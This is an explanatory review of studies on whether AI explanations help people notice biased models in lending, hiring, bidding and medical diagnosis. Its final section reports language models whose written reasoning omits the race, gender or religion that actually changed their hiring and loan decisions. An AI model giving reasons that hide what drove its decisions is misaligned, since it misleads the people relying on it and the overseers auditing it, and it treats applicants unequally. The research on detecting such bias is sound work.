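Goyal and colleagues started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an American lending website. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers invented one for each borrower. To imitate historically biased data, they assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a liberal arts college, either a women's college or a co-ed one. The colleges all had similar national rankings, so prestige shouldn't have been a clue.

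One kind of model could use gender and the other could use college. Of the features that participants saw, only college was a strong proxy for gender. Its correlation with gender was at least 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.08 for features such as occupation and state.

The 350 participants were American crowdworkers. Each judged 20 loan applicants in two rounds of ten and saw either the applicants' gender or their college, but never both. The profiles also gave five other facts, such as the size of the loan, along with the model's prediction. Participants answered on a five-point scale whether the applicant would repay on time. For each applicant, 206 participants also saw a feature-importance chart, and the other 144 saw no explanation.

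Every round had five women and five men, and the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. The ratio of 0.67 therefore reflects a difference of only one applicant. No one could reliably spot such a pattern in ten cases, especially when the profiles didn't state gender. But a participant could remove the disparity by accepting one more woman.

After the first round, participants rated how fair the model was across genders. The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the 80% rule and gave the acceptance rates for men and women. Of the participants who saw colleges, about half also got a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as zip code for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants and rated the model again.

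### People noticed direct bias and followed it anyway

The table shows how the first-round results differed between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Because the researchers ran many tests, they required a p-value of 0.0175 or less.

| Effect of seeing explanations | Gender shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
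| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Accuracy compared with the model's | +4 points* | +2 points* |

Explanations helped people notice bias when the charts named gender, but not when they named a college. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women. With the gender charts, the acceptance rate for women fell by 13 points. Each participant judged five women, so this is equivalent to about two in every three participants accepting one fewer woman. With the college charts, the equivalent was about one in three.

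The charts that named gender therefore made people more critical of the model but also more likely to follow its bias. Participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's in every group, but people who saw these charts corrected less of the bias than people who didn't.

It's hard to call these decisions simply worse, because their accuracy rose. Women in the researchers' data did repay less often, so participants who followed the model tended to make better forecasts. The charts would have helped a lender who cared only about correct forecasts.

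The accuracy figures are estimates, though, because nobody knows whether a real borrower would have repaid with an invented gender. The researchers estimated the chance of repayment with Bayes' rule:

P(repay | real features, gender) ∝ P(repay | real features) × P(repay | gender) / P(repay)

Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time, and a woman's real features suggest a 60% chance that she will. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.48 for repaying on time and 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.48 for being late. These are equal, so her chance of repaying on time becomes 50%. For applicants like her, either answer is equally likely to be right, so accuracy is a weak measure of the quality of a decision.

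Participants who reported more trust in AI systems before the task rated the college model as fairer, but general trust made no significant difference to ratings of the gender model. In the first round, trusting participants also made less equal decisions, whichever model they used. Apparently, people inclined to trust AI can still recognize bias when a chart lists gender, but are more likely to miss it when the chart lists Bryn Mawr College instead.

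### What changed when people knew about the bias

Among participants without explanations, learning that the model had failed the 80% rule didn't significantly change ratings or decisions. This is surprising, since the researchers had told them that the model accepted more men than women. Ratings did fall by 0.29 points for the gender model and 0.21 for the college model, so a modest effect is possible. Participants who also learned which colleges were associated with women lowered their ratings significantly, by 0.42 points, but the 0.06 rise in their parity ratio was not significant.

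The college results look much better for participants who had explanations. After they learned about the model's bias, their fairness ratings fell by 0.43 points, their acceptance of women rose by 7 points, and their parity ratio rose by 0.10. Among those who also learned about the colleges, fairness ratings fell by 0.66 points, acceptance of women rose by 10 points, and the parity ratio rose by 0.16. All these changes were significant. For the gender model, acceptance of women rose by a significant 8 points, but the 0.09 rise in the parity ratio just missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

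The explanations had already made these participants' first-round decisions less equal, so their improvement doesn't by itself show that explanations and disclosures work well together. The next table compares everyone with participants who had neither an explanation nor a disclosure.

| Change in parity ratio | Gender model, bias disclosed | College model, bias disclosed | College model, bias and colleges disclosed |
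|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Explanation only | −0.13* | −0.10* | −0.10* |
| Both | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Only the harm from explanations alone is significant. Disclosures mostly repaired that harm, and people who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions that were about as equal as those of people who had neither. However, people who had both gave significantly lower fairness ratings in all three cases: by 1.01 points for the gender model, by 0.27 for the college model when they learned only that it was biased, and by 0.46 when they also learned about the colleges.

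Goyal and colleagues recommend combining explanations with disclosures as a way to help people notice proxy bias, but not as a way to make decisions fairer. They suggest that explanations show people how the model's bias affected a particular applicant, which disclosures alone don't do.

The estimates are too uncertain to establish that disclosures work better with explanations. For the college model, full disclosure raised parity by 0.16 with explanations (standard error 0.035) and by 0.06 without them (standard error 0.051). The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The group without explanations was also smaller, which made a significant result less likely.

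No group went through both rounds without a disclosure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disclosures from other influences on the second round. All the participants had just answered a question about whether the model was fair across genders, which may have prompted some to look for bias. Practice may also have changed their decisions.

### Identical recommendations with different words highlighted

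In the loan experiment, treating women more equally could make forecasts less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues avoided that conflict in their study of professors and teachers because the model's stereotyped recommendations were wrong. They paid participants five pence for each correct answer, so anyone who could spot a wrong recommendation had a reason to override it.

The 14 biographies fell into these groups:

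| | Model says "professor" | Model says "teacher" |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors | 1 | 3 |
| Men professors | 3 | 0 |
| Women teachers | 0 | 3 |
| Men teachers | 3 | 1 |

All six errors fit the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The researchers also included two correct recommendations that went against the stereotype, one for a woman as a professor and one for a man as a teacher, so that participants wouldn't think the model always followed it.

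The 600 participants, recruited online, were split equally into three groups. One saw no highlighting, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research," and the third saw highlighted words that predicted gender, such as "husband." The two kinds of highlighting came from separate models that had no vocabulary in common but gave the same recommendations for these 14 people. Each explanation was faithful to its own model, unlike the misleading explanation of the bail model.

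People rated the model that used gendered words as less fair than the model that used job-related words, with averages of 2.54 and 3.53 out of 5. The group without highlighting didn't answer the fairness questions, so we can't tell whether gendered words lowered the ratings, job-related words raised them, or both.

The gendered words also led to an override rate 4.5 percentage points higher than the job-related words did, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary. Over 14 biographies, that is about two extra overrides for every three people.

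The extra overrides didn't make people more accurate. Average accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so people in all three groups were about as accurate as the model alone.

Highlighting changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without highlighting, people misclassified 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words made it wider than with no highlighting. When people misclassified teachers as professors, the gender gap followed the same pattern.

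The gender gap in errors can halve even if participants' overall accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose a participant distrusts the model when it labels women as teachers, and overrides two of these recommendations. If one woman is a professor and the other is a teacher, the participant has corrected one error and made another. Accuracy stays the same, but fewer women professors are labeled as teachers. Participants who saw gendered words did roughly this, and they also mistook more men professors for teachers.

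Whether that is an improvement depends on what the decisions are for. If a recruiter is looking for professors, female professors will miss fewer opportunities and male professors will miss more. This spreads the missed opportunities more equally, but the recruiter is no better at finding professors.

Some of the detailed comparisons are also uncertain. The increases in correct overrides for women and mistaken overrides for men, compared with no highlighting, each had a p-value of about 0.08. There is stronger evidence for the overall difference in overrides between the two kinds of highlighting, which had a p-value of 0.005.

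Participants' opinions of the model's fairness predicted how many recommendations they overrode, but not whether they overrode the right ones. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% on average, compared with 31% for those who thought it most fair. In the group with gendered words, as opinions got worse, correct and mistaken overrides rose at about the same rate. Participants answered the fairness questions after the task, so overriding many recommendations may also have led them to think the model was unfair.

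People who saw job-related words highlighted corrected fewer of the model's errors about men than people who saw no highlighting (p = 0.011). The model had misclassified these men, who were teachers, as professors, and the highlighted words may have looked like good evidence that they were.

When an explanation showed gender, participants followed the model more in the loan study but overrode it more in the biography study. Differences between the explanations may account for this. The loan charts showed gender beside several reasonable factors, such as employment and loan size, so participants could object to the use of gender and still accept the prediction because of the other factors. In the biographies, the gendered highlighting included some words that weren't obviously about gender, such as "art," but none of the job-related words, so participants who rejected gender as evidence had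 much less reason to accept the recommendation.

### Lower bids for Black hosts

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) found that explanations made decisions less fair even when race was shown openly. Participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Each real Airbnb listing included the host's race and a face photo from a research database.

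Participants had a budget for each listing and had to guess the lowest price the host would accept and bid that amount. If the bid was high enough, they earned half of the unspent budget. For example, with a budget of $200 and a host who would accept $120, a bid of $130 would earn $35 in the game, while a bid of $110 would earn nothing.

For the first ten listings, every group except a control group saw a model's prediction of the host's price. Some participants got a version that the researchers had constrained to predict similar prices for Black and White hosts, and others got an unconstrained version that predicted lower prices for Black hosts. Half of the groups with a model also saw an explanation that used colors to show how each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. For the unconstrained model, the colors consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price.

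The researchers recruited 678 people and kept 459 after removing those who failed attention checks or made implausibly low bids. They measured fairness as each participant's average bid to Black hosts minus their average bid to White hosts, as a share of the budget. The table converts the median results to dollars for a $200 budget. The matched pair was two very similar listings, one with a Black host and one with a White host.

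| How much less people bid to Black hosts | Matched pair | All ten listings |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Unconstrained model | $6.40 | $16.40 |
| No explanation | $0 | $2.20 |
| With explanation | $7.20 | $4.60 |

The choice of model had a strongly significant effect. Explanations had a smaller effect over all ten listings, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.032 for the matched pair and 0.025 for all ten). People in the control group treated Black and White hosts about equally, so the bias in the other groups' bids seems to have come mostly from the model.

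Wang and colleagues also measured how far the model pulled people towards its prediction:

influence = (participant's bid − control group's average bid) / (model's prediction − control group's average bid)

If the control group bid $150 on average, the model predicted $110 and a participant bid $130, the influence was 0.5. When the unconstrained model predicted a price below the control group's average, it influenced people more strongly for Black hosts than for White hosts, so people were doing more than copying a biased number. Explanations seemed to increase this difference too, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

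The reported effect of explanations is an average over both models. Since the constrained model's explanations showed that race hardly mattered, we expect most of the harm to come from the unconstrained model, but these averages don't show whether it did.

In the last ten tasks, participants bid without a model, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Goyal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the unfairness continued after people lost access to the model, but the study found the opposite. The exposure was short, though, and participants got no feedback during the task, so people who work with a biased model for months might learn more from it.

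### Why people don't act on the unfairness they see

Goyal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both suggest that explanations can help people rationalize a biased prediction. Comments from the loan study support this. Participants used their own opinions of a college when they had no charts, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, their opinions tended to match how the model treated the college. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college," and another that a co-ed college "is listed as a good one." The colleges had similar rankings, so these participants probably got their opinions from the bars on the chart.

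People can rationalize a prediction even when they think it is unfair. When the charts included gender, people rated the model as less fair but followed it more, perhaps because they thought it was unfair but accurate. After learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." In the researchers' invented data, women repaid less often, so discriminating against them did make the forecasts more accurate.

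Another explanation is that people want to correct the bias but can't tell which predictions to change. Even if they know that a model accepts too few women, they still don't know which women it wrongly rejected. One participant in the loan study suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but didn't know how to detect it from the charts. Participants also saw applicants one at a time, so they couldn't compare all the rejected women and choose the strongest.

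The biography study is good evidence for this account. Participants had a financial reason to catch the model's errors, and those who saw gendered words were willing to override it, but they overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. They suspected that something was wrong with the model, but this didn't help them judge whether a particular woman was a professor.

But missing information can't be the whole problem. In the loan study, participants who had both a chart and a full disclosure could have corrected individual predictions with simple arithmetic. Suppose an applicant's chart shows +0.5 for employment, −0.3 for the loan and −0.6 for a women's college. The total is −0.4, which points to late repayment, but without the college it is +0.2, which points to repayment on time. This correction would be approximate, because the models also used nine features that the charts didn't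 show, but it would be a reasonable way to choose whom to accept.

Few participants seem to have corrected for the bias. Some couldn't remember which colleges were co-ed. Others kept counting the biased feature even after the disclosure. One of them agreed that a woman would repay late because she had more negatives than positives, but the positives would have outweighed the negatives if the participant had ignored gender.

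Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with a model's help. People overrode the model when they had a strong opinion about the answer, disagreed with how the model used a feature, or knew of a limitation that made the prediction unreliable. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and the study wasn't about bias, but these reasons help explain the loan results, because someone with no opinion about Kenyon College can't easily object to how a model uses it.

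Charts of feature importance didn't improve decisions in that study and made people more likely to follow wrong predictions. Examples worked better. When Chen and colleagues showed two similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer, participants relied less on the model when it was wrong. An example can show that the model was wrong about someone similar, which a feature importance chart can't.

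The wording of the task may also explain part of the gap between opinions and decisions. Participants in the loan study were asked whether each applicant would repay on time, not whether the applicant should get a loan. They could believe that a lender should ignore gender and still predict that a woman would repay late. The bidding task had a similar problem, because Black hosts in the data charged less. Among listings matched on features such as size, reviews and neighborhood, the average price was about $135 for Black hosts and $162 for White hosts. An explanation that linked race to a lower price could therefore help participants earn more.

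Goyal and colleagues also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. After the full disclosure, many participants acknowledged the bias against women's colleges and then either chose "neutral" or agreed that the applicant would be late. Someone who refused to endorse a prediction could count as having followed it, so the study may understate how many people tried to correct for the bias they had noticed.

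A better test would ask participants to decide who should get the loan, and would explain to them both the model's reasons and its unfairness. Explanations that address fairness directly may be more useful, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports for parole decisions.

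## Are practising professionals harder to mislead?

Many participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers who had never dealt with the kinds of borrowers and defendants they were judging. Professionals know which features matter in their field, so they should be quicker to notice when an explanation contains the wrong ones.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes this case for anesthetists, who use photographs to predict whether a patient will be hard to intubate. The usual explanation for an image model is a heatmap, which colors the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. If the background is colored, the model has learned something irrelevant to the patient's airway. The paper treats color on the jaw and neck, where an experienced anesthetist would look, as a sign that the model is credible.

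But a heatmap shows which part of the image mattered, not what the model detected there. A model that used beards to infer sex would also produce a heatmap centered on the jaw, and an anesthetist would have more reason than a layperson to approve of it. Explanations persuade people by matching their expectations, and experts have definite expectations. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* says that explanations sometimes help radiologists catch obvious failures, but that a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can make them trust the model too much.

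### Hospital clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the easier case, in which the explanation should look wrong to an expert. A "biased" model here is one that is systematically wrong about some patients. The researchers recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states and measured how often they diagnosed correctly, rather than how much they said they trusted the model.

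The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed the first two cases without AI to establish a baseline. They then saw a standard model's predictions for three cases and a biased model's predictions for three others.

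*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes three biased models. Each clinician saw only one.

- One always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- One always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

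Each model's predictions for the other two diseases were the standard ones, so a clinician couldn't dismiss everything it produced.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to Malcom and Smith, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

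| | Accuracy | Change from baseline in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians who used a biased model were much less accurate than clinicians with no AI, and adding heatmaps did not restore their accuracy. The heatmaps' estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. Even so, clinicians who saw the heatmaps would almost certainly have done better without the model, as the last row of the table shows.

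According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. We would expect this error if they followed the models, because all three were biased towards finding a disease.

As a rough estimate from the table, a model without heatmaps would make clinicians less accurate overall if its predictions were biased for more than about a fifth of patients (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about a third. The true thresholds could be quite different, because the intervals are wide and real patients differ from written cases.

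### Why didn't the heatmaps help?

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who doesn't know that a model can be wrong about a whole age group has little reason to check for this.

The heatmaps were also hard to interpret. A clinician who saw color over the bones had to realize that low bone density indicates old age, and then that the model was predicting pneumonia from age alone. Crowdworkers in the loan study failed to make a similar inference from the women's colleges. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and her colleagues suggested that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

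Some clinicians may have understood the heatmap and still found a high likelihood of pneumonia reasonable, because pneumonia is common in people over 80. The X-ray filter has no medical meaning. If medical knowledge protects clinicians only against implausible predictions, they should have resisted the filter model more than the age model, but the overall figures combine all three models, so they don't show whether this happened.

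Heatmaps may add little for doctors, even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The one it described as most rigorous had 118 participants, none of them experts.

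Jabbour and colleagues ran their study as an online survey, and the clinicians' median age was only 34. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, might have got more information from the heatmaps. But an editorial published with the study predicted that time pressure on real wards would make clinicians rely on AI even more.

### Data scientists misread their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could read explanations from two tools common in their field. One, SHAP, charts Shapley values for a black-box model. The other displays a generalized additive model (GAM), which users can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

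The researchers asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems came up in their daily work. Then they built those problems into an exercise with 1994 census data, in which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven other employees explored the data and the model using one of the tools and a printed tutorial, while the researchers watched.

| Problem | Form it took in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
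|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employment | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education entered as two separate features | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too little to go on | A request to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 |

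Participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available.

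Only three of the 11 participants noticed that the education feature was duplicated. None of these faults was discrimination, but the duplication is relevant to detecting it, because a chart can split the importance of gender among its proxies in the same way.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the tools' real charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as everyone else did. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds rated its readiness highly.

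Their comments show how easily people can justify whatever a chart contains. One participant with an altered chart wrote that "white race indicates high income which makes actual sense." Another, with a genuine chart, thought the top features were reasonable and concluded that ethnic or gender bias hardly affected the model. The law students checked the bail model in much the same way, but this participant had experience of machine learning.

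Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score on the charts for individual predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. About half misunderstood the charts completely. Some expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which no such tool could do.

Experience seemed to help a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower ratings for deployment. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and individuals varied widely. One participant with four years of experience found no red flags in an altered explanation, while another with two months was worried by the spike in the late thirties.

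The survey may understate what skilled data scientists can do. The researchers advertised it on social media as well as inside the company, offered a $20 gift card, and accepted anyone who rated their own experience at least 3 out of 7. They discarded 56 of the 253 responses because they contained gibberish or the same text in every box.

### Recruiters

The managers in Kalff and Simbeck (2025), *Explained, yet misunderstood*, also gained confidence but not much understanding. The researchers showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a recreation of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants. The researchers hadn't built a bias into it, but the ranking should have raised questions, because the top candidate had an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and the dashboard didn't explain why.

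Everyone first assessed this version and then one with an explanation. The explanation listed the important features, showed what would have to change for a different result, or described the model's general criteria. Managers' ratings of the dashboard, which covered trust, transparency and usefulness, rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average with all three kinds. These increases were statistically significant, but everyone saw the explained version second, so familiarity may account for some of the increase.

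To test understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked five factual questions about what was on the screen, which could be answered "yes," "no" or "you can't tell." Guessing would get 1.67 right on average. Managers with little knowledge of AI scored 2.93 before they saw an explanation of what would have to change for a different result, and 2.36 afterwards.

Only managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly improved significantly when they saw the important features, from 1.98 to 3.35. But this group had started with the lowest score, which Kalff and Simbeck found suspicious, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Nobody in the study had to choose a candidate, so we don't know whether the extra trust would have led to worse hiring.

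Recruiters at work may use such a system less than participants in an experiment do. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a workflow in which recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, and often search by hand as well.

### When experts do find the fault

Explanations have exposed real faults in medical models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Closer inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, so its predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps and other methods to examine models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images, and found that the models relied on shortcuts.

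The people who found these faults were examining the model, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study were trying to diagnose patients. An investigator can also compare many explanations at once. One heatmap with color over the bones might look like a quirk, but the pattern would be hard to miss in a hundred of them, all from patients over 80. The anesthesiology paper recommends checking whether heatmaps differ systematically between demographic groups, and notes that published studies have not routinely done this.

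Professionals can also recognize bias if they see a model's results instead of its features. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, most of the human resources employees recognized the bias, but so did most of the job seekers, which suggests that the fairness tool they all used mattered more than professional experience.

Machine-learning skill and medical knowledge each seem to give people only part of what they need to avoid being misled. The clinicians knew that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia but had little practice with heatmaps. The data scientists had the technical background, but many accepted odd patterns about age and income that they could have questioned using everyday knowledge. None of these experiments tested professional fairness auditors, who should be familiar with both proxies and explanations.

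### Professionals and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing experts with the public. In the study, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians used an AI system for diagnosing skin conditions. Lay people who read explanations written by a language model were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited either way. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled.

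This is the best evidence that expertise protects people, but physicians were not immune. Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The results may also have changed between the preprint and the version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. According to a summary on TechFeed, a Japanese site, the published version found that the written explanations harmed the physicians.

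According to TechFeed, lay people had to distinguish melanomas from moles, while physicians chose between four skin diseases, so the difference between the groups could come partly from the tasks. The researchers had also balanced the AI's performance across skin tones, so the study did not test whether physicians would notice a model that performed poorly for one group of patients.

None of these studies asked professionals and lay people to judge the same biased model from the same explanation. Jabbour and colleagues had no lay group, so we can't tell whether medical training reduced the damage from the biased models. Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without machine-learning experience.

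These studies also didn't show professionals an explanation designed to hide a prohibited feature behind the features they would expect. The clinicians' heatmaps showed the fault, and many clinicians followed the model anyway. The misleading explanation of the bail model would be a harder test. Judges would probably do no better than the law students did, since none of the rules in that explanation would look wrong to them.

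## Do explanations written by language models have the same effect?

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary prose. If a recruiter asks one whether to interview an applicant, it can write a paragraph about the applicant's skills and experience before answering yes or no. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. The recruiter can also ask for reasons after the model answers.

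Fidelity is hard to apply to explanations written by a language model, because they aren't fitted to the model's outputs. Unlike the bail rules, a paragraph that describes an applicant as a strong leader with an outdated résumé doesn't predict the decision on the next applicant. It will nearly always match the decision on the applicant it describes, because the same model produced both.

A language model's written reasoning can change its answer, because each piece of text the model produces depends on the text before it. But the reasoning doesn't have to include everything that affected the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reported that language models gave reasons that didn't mention a bias that had changed their answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the early evidence that written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to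 a model's decisions.

### One résumé, two sets of reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés for IT jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and a man or a woman. Every prompt included an instruction meant to prevent bias.

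In a simple version of the hiring task, the models treated candidates of different races and genders almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or a warning that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

Asking models for reasons changed some of their hiring decisions. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given Meta's job description and answered only yes or no, they favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. That gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but a gap returned when the job was also highly selective.

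Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasons, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review them. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, with no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning.

One of those résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The model accepted it when the name was "Tamika Williams" and rejected it when the name was "Todd Baker."

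| | Tamika Williams (accepted) | Todd Baker (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Military and government work | Core skills would transfer | Might not suit a tech company |
| Technical skills | Might not match Meta's current needs | No explicit mention of modern tools |
| Résumé format | Could be more polished, but not a reason to reject her | Outdated, and a reason to reject him |

A recruiter who read only the reasons for rejecting Baker would have little cause to object, because the concerns are relevant to the job. The model raised nearly the same concerns about Williams but gave them less weight, and a reader can't discover this without seeing both versions.

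A language model can give different answers to the same borderline résumé, so some of the 63 changes may be due to chance, and this pair alone doesn't prove that race or gender decided the outcome. The gap in interview rates is better evidence of bias. Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal activity of four open models to neutralize patterns linked to race and gender, which typically cut the gap to less than one percentage point. They couldn't do this with the commercial models whose reasoning they had checked.

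Replacing the names with a proxy, membership of a college alumni network, had a similar effect. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to delete race and gender from their candidate rules to produce a misleading explanation, but these models left out race without being told to. They may have learned to do so partly from their training text, since people who write down reasons for a hiring decision rarely list race. The instructions against discrimination may also have discouraged the models from mentioning it.

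### Small biases in many models

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might matter, then made two versions of each application that differed in one feature. They counted the feature as a hidden bias if it met two conditions:

- Changing it moved decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
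- The model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Comparing the two directions accounts for random changes in the model's decisions. Suppose a model evaluates 2,500 pairs of loan applications. In 150 pairs it approves only the applicant from a minority religion, and in 57 it approves only the applicant from the majority religion. Random changes should split about evenly, so the difference of 93 pairs, or 3.7% of the total, is the estimated effect of religion.

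Those counts are invented, but the researchers did find a 3.7-point effect for Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applicants with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one and as outweighed by good credit for the other. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on three tasks. The table shows how many had a hidden bias and how large the effects were.

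| Task | Applications | Favored women | Favored racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 points |

None of the hidden biases favored men or the racial majority. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports bias in the same direction in hiring decisions by 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates. The racial bias in these models is mostly the opposite of the bail model's, but they still use prohibited features.

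The effects are also much smaller than in the bail model. If a bias shifts 4 decisions in every 100, the written reasons could be a reasonable account of most of the others. Some of the estimates are uncertain. About a third of the detected biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and rewriting an application can change more than the intended feature. But the strict statistical tests probably missed some real biases. When the researchers gave a model secret instructions to be biased, their method detected 85% of the cases.

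Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes described such features as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." Arcuschin and colleagues count a denial like this as a mention, so they would not count a model that used race while denying it as having a hidden bias, even though a reader might find the denial more reassuring than silence.

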